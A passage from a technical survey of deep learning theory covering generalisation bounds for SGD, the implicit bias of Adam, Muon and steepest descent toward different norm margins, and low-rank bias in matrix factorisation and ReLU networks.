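Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, did so for the squared loss $\frac12(f(x)-y)^2$, for which the implicit bias differs from that of classification losses. With labels of size at most 1 and an average loss of $\mathcal L$, gradient flow increases the squared norm of each layer at a rate of at most

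$$2\sqrt{2\mathcal L}\,\big(1-\sqrt{2\mathcal L}\big).$$

Integrating this rate over the training time gives the cumulative loss $C(T)$, which is small if the loss falls quickly. Substituting $C(T)$ into a Frobenius-norm bound gives a generalisation gap of order $(\kappa^2+C(T))^{L/2}/\sqrt n$, where $\kappa^2$ reflects the size of the initial weights. Wang and Ma extended the result to gradient descent and SGD, assuming that the network's outputs stay bounded and that the step size decays on a particular schedule.

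In experiments on two classes of CIFAR-10, the cumulative loss of a VGG-16 network rose from 6.6 with true labels to 50.6 when 80% of the labels were noise. The smaller VGG-11 had a cumulative loss of 15.5, consistent with smaller networks usually having higher test error. These results are encouraging for the cumulative loss as a complexity measure, but the bound is very loose at this depth. With 16 layers, 10,000 images and a cumulative loss of 6.6, it is about $6.6^8/100$, or 36,000, ignoring constants. Wang and Ma report non-vacuous bounds for networks of three and four layers on a regression problem and on two MNIST digits.

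Two later papers control the distance from initialisation instead. Both assume that the data are separable by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the kernel of the linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start of training. This means that some linear function of these gradients classifies every example with margin at least $\gamma$. Very wide networks can then fit the data without their weights moving far.

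Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, studied deep networks with smooth activations and the logistic loss. They analysed how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, rather than using Rademacher complexity. For small enough step sizes, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most $2.2/n$ times the sum of the training losses over all steps. After about $n$ steps, the test loss is of order $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$, up to logarithms, where $L$ is now the number of hidden layers.

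The width must be at least on the order of $(6r)^{6L+4}$, where $r$ is the distance from the initial weights to some weights with low training loss. Even for $r=1$ and two hidden layers, this is about $3\times10^{12}$ units. In experiments with 250 to 600 units per layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), the formula closely followed the measured test loss. Taheri and colleagues caution that they could not check the width condition and used a single training sample for each estimate, so the curves are approximations, not verified bounds.

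*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies deep ReLU networks with fixed output weights and inputs of length 1. Its argument resembles Shamir's for linear models. If some reference weights near the initial weights have a low training loss, gradient descent stays close to them, and the paper bounds the Rademacher complexity of this neighbourhood alone. Near the initial weights, the change in the output is a sum of one contribution per layer, so the bound does not contain the product of spectral norms, which grows exponentially with depth.

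The resulting test loss, averaged over training steps, is of order $L^6/(n\gamma^2)$ up to logarithms. The dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$ is the best possible, but the constants are too large for practical use. With $L=5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the expression falls below 1 only beyond about 1.6 million examples, and the width must be at least of order $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, or $10^{19}$. Li and colleagues tested the rate on a synthetic task in which the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates and $1/\gamma$ is of order $d$. A two-layer network with 128 units had a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$, which matches the predicted dependence on $d$ and $n$.

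Staying near the initial weights can increase the number of examples a network needs. Theorems for this regime require about $d^2$ examples on tasks of this type. Taheri and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with a quadratic activation and a step size as large as its width needs only about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and about $\log d$ steps. The large steps move the weights far from their initial values, outside the region that the distance-based bounds cover.

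## Other optimisers favour other norms, 2018 onward

Developers mostly train large models with Adam or Muon, and neither follows the gradient as gradient descent does. Soudry and colleagues noted in 2017 that switching to Adam changes the implicit bias. The $\ell_2$ margin results may therefore reveal little about these models, and we need to work out which norm each optimiser keeps small.

### Steepest descent in a general norm

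Steepest descent fixes a norm and, among all steps of size 1 in that norm, takes the one that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\|u\|\le1}\;u\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(w).$$

Steepest descent under the $\ell_2$ norm is gradient descent with a normalised step. Under the $\ell_1$ norm it becomes coordinate descent, because the loss falls fastest when the whole step goes to the weight whose gradient is largest in absolute value. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry of a vector, so every weight can move by the full amount at once. This gives sign descent, which moves each weight by the same distance against the sign of its gradient.

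Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that on linearly separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin measured in that norm. The margin $\min_i w\cdot z_i/\|w\|$, where $z_i$ is the $i$th input multiplied by its $\pm 1$ label, tends to its largest possible value $\gamma$ from any starting point. They found no comparable description of steepest descent for losses that reach their minimum at a finite prediction, such as squared error.

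A single training example with input $(2,1)$ and label $+1$ shows how the optimisers differ. The gradient always points along the input, so each optimiser keeps moving in its own fixed direction.

| Method | Norm | Limiting direction | Margin at norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $(2,1)$ | 2.24 |
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | $(1,0)$ | 2 |
| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | $(1,1)$ | 3 |

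The proof is short in the limit of small steps. Let $u$ be a classifier of norm 1 with margin $\gamma$. Moving along $u$ would lower the summed exponential loss at a rate of at least $\gamma\mathcal L$, and steepest descent lowers it at least as fast. If the weights start at zero and there are $n$ examples, then after time $T$ the loss satisfies $\log(1/\mathcal L)\ge\gamma T-\log n$, and the norm of the weights is at most $T$. The smallest margin is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so the normalised margin is at least $\gamma-(\log n)/T$.

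The choice of norm also affects robustness. An example's margin divided by $\|w\|$ is its distance to the decision boundary in the dual norm ($\ell_\infty$ for $\ell_1$, and vice versa). *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this to show that steepest descent in a given norm finds the linear classifier most robust to input changes measured in the dual norm. Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in $\ell_1$, therefore gives the most protection against small changes to every input coordinate at once.

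### Adam and Muon

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$ for the gradient $g$ and $v$ for its square. The update is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon},$$

where the stability constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. When the gradient changes slowly, $m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt v$ is close to $|g|$, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

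Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It averages the gradients of a weight matrix into a matrix $M$ with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, then moves the weights along $-UV^\top$, which is $-M$ with every non-zero singular value set to 1. For example, if $M$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, $UV^\top$ is the identity matrix. Among all matrices with spectral norm at most 1, $UV^\top$ has the largest inner product with $M$, so Muon is steepest descent in the spectral norm with averaged gradients.

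Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that for linear classifiers with several classes, sign descent and Adam maximise the margin relative to the largest entry of the weight matrix, and spectral descent maximises it relative to the spectral norm.

In 2021 Bohan Wang and colleagues proved that a version of Adam without the average $m$ favours the $\ell_2$ margin on homogeneous networks. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam favours the $\ell_\infty$ margin on linear models. The results differ because the 2024 proof leaves out $\varepsilon$. As the loss tends to zero, so do the gradients, and $\sqrt v$ eventually falls far below any fixed $\varepsilon$. The update is then close to $\eta m/\varepsilon$, which is gradient descent with a rescaled step.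 Without $\varepsilon$, dividing by $\sqrt v$ keeps cancelling the size of the gradient.

Which limit matters depends on how long training lasts. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, trained two-layer networks on a pair of MNIST digits using Adam's default $\varepsilon$. After the networks fitted the training data, Adam first raised the $\ell_\infty$ margin, as sign descent did. Once the loss fell below $10^{-7}$, Adam lowered this margin and slowly raised the $\ell_2$ margin. Training and test accuracy had settled long before then, so the $\ell_\infty$ result describes a typical run better.

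### Deep networks

Tsilivis and colleagues extended Lyu and Li's margin theorem to steepest descent in any norm, under similar assumptions. Once the summed loss is below 1, the smoothed margin $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$, with $\|\theta\|$ measured in the chosen norm, never decreases.

Their proof is shorter than the original. Let $s$ be the speed of the weights in the chosen norm, with the step scaled so that the loss falls at rate $s^2$. The inequality from Lyu and Li's proof, $\theta\cdot(-\nabla\mathcal L)\ge L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$, still holds, and its left side is at most $\|\theta\|s$. Therefore

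$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{s^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\;\ge\;\frac{Ls}{\|\theta\|}\;\ge\;L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|.$$

Every limiting direction is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the chosen norm subject to every margin being at least 1. As with gradient flow, a KKT point need not be an optimum. The version published in 2025 proved the KKT result only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded sign and coordinate descent. A later version covers every norm.

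Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, added momentum to the analysis. Muon favours keeping the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices small, and Adam without $\varepsilon$ favours keeping the largest absolute weight small. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam the remaining weights, as is common, the favoured norm also depends on the learning rates. It is the larger of two quantities: the largest absolute weight trained by Adam, and the largest spectral norm trained by Muon multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base learning rate to Muon's.

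These theorems need more assumptions than those for steepest descent. The output must be a smooth function of the weights, the learning rate must decay faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, and the weights must converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin. The proof extends to ReLU networks if the active units eventually stop changing, but this condition appeared to fail in the paper's experiments.

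Those experiments used 2,048 MNIST digits, two-layer networks with ReLU or squared ReLU units, and ten random seeds. Each network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and training stopped when the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalised gradient descent achieved the largest $\ell_2$ margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The ReLU networks followed the same pattern even though the theorem does not cover them.

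### Adam's learning-rate schedule

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, found that Adam's bias changes when the learning rate decays slowly or stays constant, as it often does in practice. They analysed full-batch Adam with a learning rate proportional to $t^\alpha$ and no $\varepsilon$, assuming that the loss tends to zero and the normalised margin stays above some positive constant.

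| Schedule | Examples for three layers | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<\frac1L-1$ | $t^{-0.7}$ | $\ell_\infty$, for smooth networks whose direction converges |
| $\frac1L-1\le\alpha\le\frac1L-\frac12$ | $t^{-0.5}$, $t^{-0.3}$ | $\ell_\infty$, if the gradient's direction converges and has no zero entries |
| $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$ | $t^{-0.1}$, constant | A weighted $\ell_2$ margin that differs between runs |

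The last row includes a constant learning rate for any network with more than two layers. In this regime the squared gradients shrink faster than their old values decay in the running average $v$, so early gradients dominate $v$ and the ratios between its entries stop changing. Adam then becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed scaling for each weight that depends on the training history. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no convex function of the weights, including any squared norm, describes the limit for every dataset and starting point.

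They also showed that how fast the loss falls late in training depends mainly on $\beta_2$, which sets how quickly $v$ decays. With the common value of 0.999, the loss falls by a factor of $e$ about every 2,000 steps, for any schedule with $\alpha>\frac1L-1$.

On 1,024 MNIST images with three-layer ReLU networks, the schedule $t^{-0.7}$ gave the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin and the two slowest-decaying schedules gave the smallest. This ordering also held with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and ordinary initial weights.

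### Mini-batches

Most of these theorems assume that every step uses the whole training set. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give a simple case in which sign descent fails with small batches. The data are one input in each class, $(1,-\epsilon)$ in class 1 and $(\epsilon,-1)$ in class 2, with $0<\epsilon<1$. The inputs have the same sign in each coordinate but belong to different classes, so their steps point in exactly opposite directions. Starting from zero and using one example at a time, sign descent never classifies both correctly, although the data are separable.

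Momentum helps by averaging over batches. For linear classifiers with $m$ batches per epoch and inputs of $\ell_1$ norm at most $R$, Li and colleagues guarantee a normalised margin approaching at least

$$\gamma-2(1-\beta)\,m(m^2-1)R,$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum parameter. With ten batches and $\gamma/R=0.1$, this is positive only if $\beta$ exceeds about 0.99995. Practice is more forgiving. On 200 synthetic examples in batches of 20, normalised SGD came close to the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin solution with $\beta=0.99$, but not with $\beta=0.5$. Correcting each batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the epoch restores the full-batch limit for every batch size, at a slower guaranteed rate.

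Adam is more sensitive to batch size because the average of squared batch gradients is not the square of the average gradient. If two examples have gradients 10 and −9 for a weight, the mean is 0.5 but the root mean square is about 9.5, so Adam's step is about a twentieth of the full sign step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin classifier. For other data the limit can depend on the inputs themselves. They also proved that sign descent with momentum keeps its $\ell_\infty$ bias at any batch size when the batches repeat in a fixed cycle.

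### When Muon behaves like gradient descent

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step takes a lot of compute, so practical Muon approximates $UV^\top$. It divides the gradient matrix $G$ by $\|G\|_F+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, on separable linear data and with a small enough constant step size, this version of Muon converges to the Frobenius maximum-margin direction, the same limit as gradient descent.

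The cause resembles the one for Adam. Once $\|G\|_F$ is far below $\varepsilon$, the normalised matrix is so small that the polynomial approximately multiplies it by a constant, which makes the update nearly proportional to $G$. Five applications of Muon's polynomial multiply very small singular values by $3.4445^5\approx485$, so with the default $\varepsilon$ the gradient norm has to fall well below about $2\times10^{-10}$ before the update becomes nearly proportional to $G$, and few real training runs get that far.

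Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero does not restore the spectral bias. In one example, where the input matrix is diagonal with entries $(2,1)$, the ratio of the diagonal entries is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution. Applying the polynomial five times gives a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral limit by using a different, cubic polynomial and increasing the number of applications logarithmically during training. Their formula gives 63 applications at step 300,000.

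### Matching the bound to the optimiser

A norm-based bound helps explain generalisation only if the optimiser keeps that norm small relative to the margins. Replacing the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the bound for linear predictors gives a version for sign descent. If no weight exceeds $W$ and inputs have length at most $R$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $WR\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The factor $\sqrt d$ cancels if the $\ell_\infty$ margin also grows as $\sqrt d$, which can happen when most coordinates carry some signal. If only one of 10,000 coordinates carries signal, the bound is 100 times larger than for a problem with that coordinate alone.

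The mismatch is worse for deep networks. Copying each hidden unit and splitting its output weights equally among the copies shrinks the largest output weight without changing the function, so Adam's $\ell_\infty$ bias gives no width-independent guarantee like the one the Frobenius norm provides.

Muon's norm appears in the spectral complexity of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, through the product of spectral norms. But that measure also contains the ratio of a larger norm to the spectral norm in each layer, and a bias towards small spectral norms does not reduce this ratio.

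### Evidence from test error

Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether a larger margin in the right norm lowers test error. They trained networks on Gaussian inputs labelled by a narrower, sparse two-layer ReLU network. Coordinate descent, which favours sparse weights, should have done best and sign descent worst. Coordinate descent did have more runs with good test accuracy, but these were not consistently the runs with the largest margins. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent once the network fitted the data helped only slightly. They concluded that the margin alone was unlikely to explain large differences in test error and that early training matters too.

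*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) found that the optimiser has a larger effect when models are trained to withstand altered inputs, where the choice of steepest descent algorithm changes the error on those inputs.

Two recent papers on linear models derive test error from the norm the optimiser favours. *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) compares Adam and Muon with row-normalised gradient descent, which scales the update for each class to length 1. In its data, each class is a Gaussian cloud around a random centre, and the number of classes is proportional to the dimension $d$. In the limit of long training, the row-normalised method's weight vector for each class points at the class centre. Adam's weight vector points along the signs of the centre's coordinates, on average 37° away from the centre, and Muon's is about 21°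 away from the centre when there are twice as many classes as dimensions. The row-normalised method has the lowest test error for large $d$. With test noise of the same variance as the centres and $d=100$, the leading term of the theory gives Adam about 9,000 times the error of the row-normalised method, though both errors are tiny.

The ranking of the optimisers depends on the data. If the coordinates in which the centres vary most are also the noisiest, Adam can do best, but randomly rotating the data reverses the ranking again. In experiments with 60 classes in 20 dimensions, the row-normalised method was the most accurate on all 30 random draws. It also reached the lowest validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) when Kim and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a language model with 60 million parameters.

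*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) shows that the arrangement of the noise can determine whether gradient descent or spectral descent generalises better. Each input matrix contained a shared signal and a rank-one pattern unique to that example, which a classifier can use to memorise a wrong label. With 100 examples and 45% of the labels flipped, both methods fitted every label after one step. When the unique patterns shared a direction, spectral descent was nearly perfect on new data and gradient descent was close to chance. When the patterns pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

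In this model the spectral margin problem can have several solutions, so Braun and colleagues followed the training dynamics to find which one spectral descent selects. They also proved that, in several regimes, a single spectral step fits all the noisy labels. In these regimes, the resulting classifier has a much lower test error than the one that continued training approaches, even though the latter has the largest possible spectral margin.

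## Regression and matrix factorisation: where norms fail to describe the bias, 2017 onward

In linear regression, a norm describes the implicit bias exactly, since gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit the data. The margin theorems give a similar but weaker description for deep networks trained with classification losses. Researchers hoped that some norm would also describe what deep networks learn with squared error, and they first looked for it in networks without ReLUs.

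### Completing a matrix with gradient descent

Matrix completion is the task of recovering a matrix from some of its entries, for example, filling in a table of film ratings when each user has rated only a few films. The observed entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set. Infinitely many matrices fit the observed entries, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. A standard choice is the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. If the true matrix has low rank, this method recovers it exactly, given enough observed entries and some technical conditions.

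One can instead write the matrix as a product $W=W_2W_1$ and run gradient descent on the entries of the two factors, which trains a two-layer linear network. With full-sized factors the product can be any matrix, so the factorisation alone does not restrict the solution. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tested a symmetric version, $X=UU^\top$, on 50-by-50 matrices. They generated a matrix of rank 2 and took 300 random linear measurements of it, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix this size. Gradient descent on $U$, with small steps and a starting point near zero, recovered the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of the result was close to the smallest possible. With only 25 measurements, too few for recovery, it still tended to reach solutions with a low nuclear norm.

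Gunasekar et al. (2017) conjectured that as the initialisation shrinks to zero, gradient flow on the factors converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. If so, a two-layer linear network trained without weight decay would still minimise the norm that weight decay makes it minimise.

They proved this when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that $A_iA_j=A_jA_i$ for every pair. The simplest case has a single measurement, which fixes the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $A$ and $X$. Gradient flow from $\alpha I$ then gives $X=\alpha\,e^{2sA}$, where the number $s$ changes during training. Suppose $A$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1 and the measured value is 2, so that $2x_1+x_2=2$. The flow gives $x_1=\alpha e^{4s}$ and $x_2=\alpha e^{2s}$, so $x_2=\sqrt{\alpha x_1}$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the solution tends to $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, which has the smallest nuclear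 norm, 1. Gradient descent on $X$ itself would end at $(0.8,0.4)$, which has a nuclear norm of 1.2.

Observing individual entries usually breaks the assumption. The measurements of entries (1,2) and (2,3) of a symmetric matrix, for example, do not commute.

### What depth adds

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, compared products of two, three and four full-sized factors on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When they observed many entries, every depth and the minimum-nuclear-norm method recovered the matrix. When they observed fewer, the deeper factorisations were clearly more accurate than the two-layer one. All three had a lower effective rank (a smooth version of rank) than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, but a higher nuclear norm.

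The test needs scarce data because with plentiful data the solution of least nuclear norm is also the solution of least rank. In 2018 Yuanzhi Li, Tengyu Ma and Hongyang Zhang proved the conjecture assuming sufficiently many well-behaved measurements. The two solutions coincide under that assumption too, so the proof does not show whether gradient descent favours low nuclear norm or low rank.

Gradient descent on $L$ linear layers does not, in general, minimise the depth-dependent penalty that weight decay imposes, which is the sum of $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ over the singular values of their product. Arora and colleagues proved that with commuting measurements, the limit has the least nuclear norm at every depth. In one of their examples the limit is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0, but replacing the zeros at positions (1,2) and (2,1) by 0.5 also fits the data. This changes the nonzero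 singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, which leaves the nuclear norm at 2 but lowers the sum of $\sigma_i^{2/3}$ from 2 to 1.94, so three-layer gradient flow does not minimise that sum.

They looked at the training dynamics instead. Suppose the factors start out balanced, which is approximately true of weights near zero. Then each singular value of the product of $L$ factors changes at the rate

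$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=-L\,\sigma_i^{\,2-2/L}\;u_i^\top\nabla\ell(W)\,v_i,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of $W$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors. Large singular values grow faster than small ones, and more so in deeper networks. If two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01 and the loss pulls on them equally, the larger one grows 10 times as fast with two factors, 22 times with three and 32 times with four. Without a factorisation the two would grow at the same rate. The result is a few large singular values and many that have hardly moved from zero.

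### A matrix on which every norm diverges

These experiments left open whether some other norm might describe the outcome. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, answered with a 2-by-2 example. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry $w$ is missing:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}w&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

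The determinant is $-1$ for every $w$, so no choice of $w$ gives a matrix of rank 1. But the singular values multiply to 1, so as the larger one grows, the smaller one shrinks. The smaller one is the distance to the nearest matrix of rank 1.

| Missing entry $w$ | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.099 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.010 | 100.02 |

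Any norm of the matrix grows without limit as $|w|$ does, so keeping a norm small keeps $w$ within a bounded range. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at $w=0$. The matrix, however, gets close to rank 1 only as $|w|$ goes to infinity.

Training sends it to infinity if the determinant of the product matrix starts out positive. By the growth law above, a singular value that shrinks towards zero slows down in proportion or more, so it never reaches zero, and the determinant cannot change sign. While the fit is still imperfect, a positive determinant means

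$$w\,W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}.$$

Once the off-diagonal entries are close to 1, $|w|$ must exceed roughly $1/|W_{22}|$. To fit the last observation, gradient flow has to push $W_{22}$ towards 0, so $|w|$ grows without limit. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, $|w|$ is at least about 70 at a loss of $10^{-4}$ and at least about 7,000 at $10^{-8}$.

The theorem covers gradient flow from balanced weights at any depth of two or more. Under the usual symmetric random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, because flipping the sign of one row reverses the determinant's sign without changing the distribution. Scaling the initial weights down doesn't change this probability, since it preserves the sign of the determinant. The theorem describes what happens as the loss falls, but Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only the case of two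 factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity. In their experiments, gradient descent drove the loss towards zero, and the missing entry grew as the loss fell, most strongly with three or more factors.

The example does not require the bottom-right observation to be exactly zero. If it is 0.01, the choice $w=0.01$ fits the data with a nuclear norm of 2. Gradient flow that starts from a positive determinant can fit the data only with $w\ge100$, where the nuclear norm is at least 100.01. The effect weakens as the observation grows.

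Razin and Cohen point out that they did not formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which assumes that training converges to a finite matrix that fits the data. They suggest that rank is a more useful description of the implicit bias than norms are.

### Learning one rank at a time

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gave the formal refutation and proposed an account of what gradient flow does instead. Suppose we observe every entry of a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1, and start gradient flow from $10^{-6}$ times the identity. Each diagonal entry $\sigma$ then follows $d\sigma/dt=2\sigma(\mu-\sigma)$, where $\mu$ is its target. The larger entry is halfway to its target at time 2.5 and the smaller one at time 6.9. At time 4 they are 3.00 and 0.003, so the learned matrix is nearly the best rank-1 approximation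 of the target. A smaller starting point lengthens the delay between learning the first entry and the second.

With partial observations, Li and colleagues argue that gradient flow also increases the rank of the matrix in stages. Near zero, one direction grows exponentially faster than the others, so the matrix first becomes approximately rank 1. Gradient flow then settles close to a solution of the problem restricted to rank 1. If this does not fit the data, the flow eventually escapes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which adds one to the rank. It stops at the first rank where it can fit the data. They call the algorithm that follows these steps greedy low-rank learning. They proved that gradient flow is equivalent to it in the first stage if one direction is strictly fastest, and in later stages under further technical assumptions. On 20-by-20 matrices of rank 3 with 30%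 of the entries observed, the path of gradient descent approached that of the greedy algorithm as the initial values shrank.

This account led to their counterexample, a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix whose observed entries are (1,3), equal to 1, and (1,4) and (2,3), both equal to 100. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, whereas gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation finds a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

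*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) found that whether rank describes the result better than the nuclear norm depends on which entries are observed. If the observations connect all the rows and columns, training usually finds the lowest rank. If they fall into separate groups, it may not, and the nuclear norm may still describe the result. The simplest disconnected case is a 2-by-2 matrix with both diagonal entries observed and equal to 1. Filling in the other two entries with 1 would give rank 1. But the first observation trains only the first row of one factor and the first column of the other, and the second observation trains only the second row and column. Training does not align these two groups of weights, so the result generally has rank 2. If the initial weights are very small, its nuclear norm is still close to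 2, the least possible.

Arora and colleagues found that shrinking the starting point changed their results for two factors but not for three or four. Li and colleagues explain this by proving, for a special initialisation, that deeper factorisations follow the greedy path from much larger starting points than two-factor ones do. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) still describes the conditions on initialisation in earlier proofs as very restrictive.

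### A single ReLU unit

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, asked whether any function of the weights, not only a norm, could describe the bias of a nonlinear network. They studied the smallest such network, a single unit $\phi(w\cdot x)$ trained on squared error by gradient flow from zero. If the activation is strictly increasing, like the leaky ReLU, gradient flow finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, as in linear regression, but this does not hold for the ReLU.

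Their dataset has the inputs $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,g,g)$, with labels 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples fix the first two weights at 5 and $-1$. The third only requires the unit to be inactive, which holds for every $w=(5,-1,s)$ with $s\le0$ and any $g\ge0$. Of these weight vectors, the one with the smallest Euclidean norm has $s=0$. Early in training, the unit is active on the third example, and gradient descent lowers the third weight below zero. The weight stops changing once the unit becomes inactive on that example. The final $s$ is about $-0.04$ for $g=1$, $-0.11$ for $g=2$ and $-0.21$ for $g=5$.

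Training on different datasets can end at different weights that each fit all of those datasets exactly. If training always minimised some function $\mathcal R(w)$ among the exact fits, $\mathcal R$ would have to take the same value at all these end points. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to all non-zero weights by rotating and rescaling the data. $\mathcal R$ would therefore have to be constant over the non-zero weights, so it could not favour one exact fit over another.

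An approximate description is still possible. In the example with $g=5$, the weights are only about 0.1% longer than the shortest fit. In general, if gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, its final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest exact fit $w^*$. The ReLU never decreases, so each training example either pulls $w$ towards $w^*$ or leaves the distance between them unchanged. The final weights are therefore no farther from $w^*$ than zero is, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of 2. Doubling the norm changes a generalisation bound only by a constant factor, so the norm-based explanation still holds for a single unit.

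For a network with one hidden unit, $v\,\phi(w\cdot x)$, they reached a similar conclusion. A function of the weights can capture only the bias towards layers of equal norm. This proof relies on an assumption about where training ends, which they checked numerically but did not prove. Neither result excludes a measure that also depends on the data.

### Rank in nonlinear networks

A network with one hidden unit is too small to test for a preference for low rank, so the evidence has to come from larger models. To check whether the rank description holds more generally, Razin and Cohen also experimented with tensor factorisation, which extends matrix factorisation to arrays with three or more dimensions. It corresponds to a convolutional network whose hidden units multiply their inputs. Gradient descent from small weights recovered arrays of low rank from a subset of their entries. Noam Razin's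 thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), also gives theoretical support for this tendency. *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025) describes a related result for deeper factorisations, where low rank translates into a preference for local patterns in the input. Adding a penalty against locality helped convolutional networks make better use of distant parts of an image.

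The evidence for ReLU networks is more mixed. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, 2022) studied a two-layer network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. The inputs and targets have length 1, the inputs are between 90° and 180° apart, and the targets are linearly independent. A first layer of rank 1 can fit these data exactly if the two hidden units point in opposite directions. They proved that gradient flow from small weights never finds such a fit, because a unit that is active on only one input moves along that input, and the inputs do not point in opposite directions.

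In an experiment with inputs just over 90° apart, 79 of 288 runs reached a negligible loss, and in all 79 the weight matrices were far from rank 1. Low norm describes this result better than low rank does. For inputs 120° apart, the best fit with a rank-1 first layer has a squared weight norm of about 4.6, while two units that each point along one input need only 4.

*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) constructs data that a rank-2 ReLU network can fit with a smaller norm than any rank-1 network can. When the initial weights are small enough, the hidden units align with a single direction early in training, and a weak weight-decay penalty then fails to move the network to the rank-2 solution. Training from small weights can thus miss the smallest norm, as it does here, and it can miss the smallest rank on another dataset.

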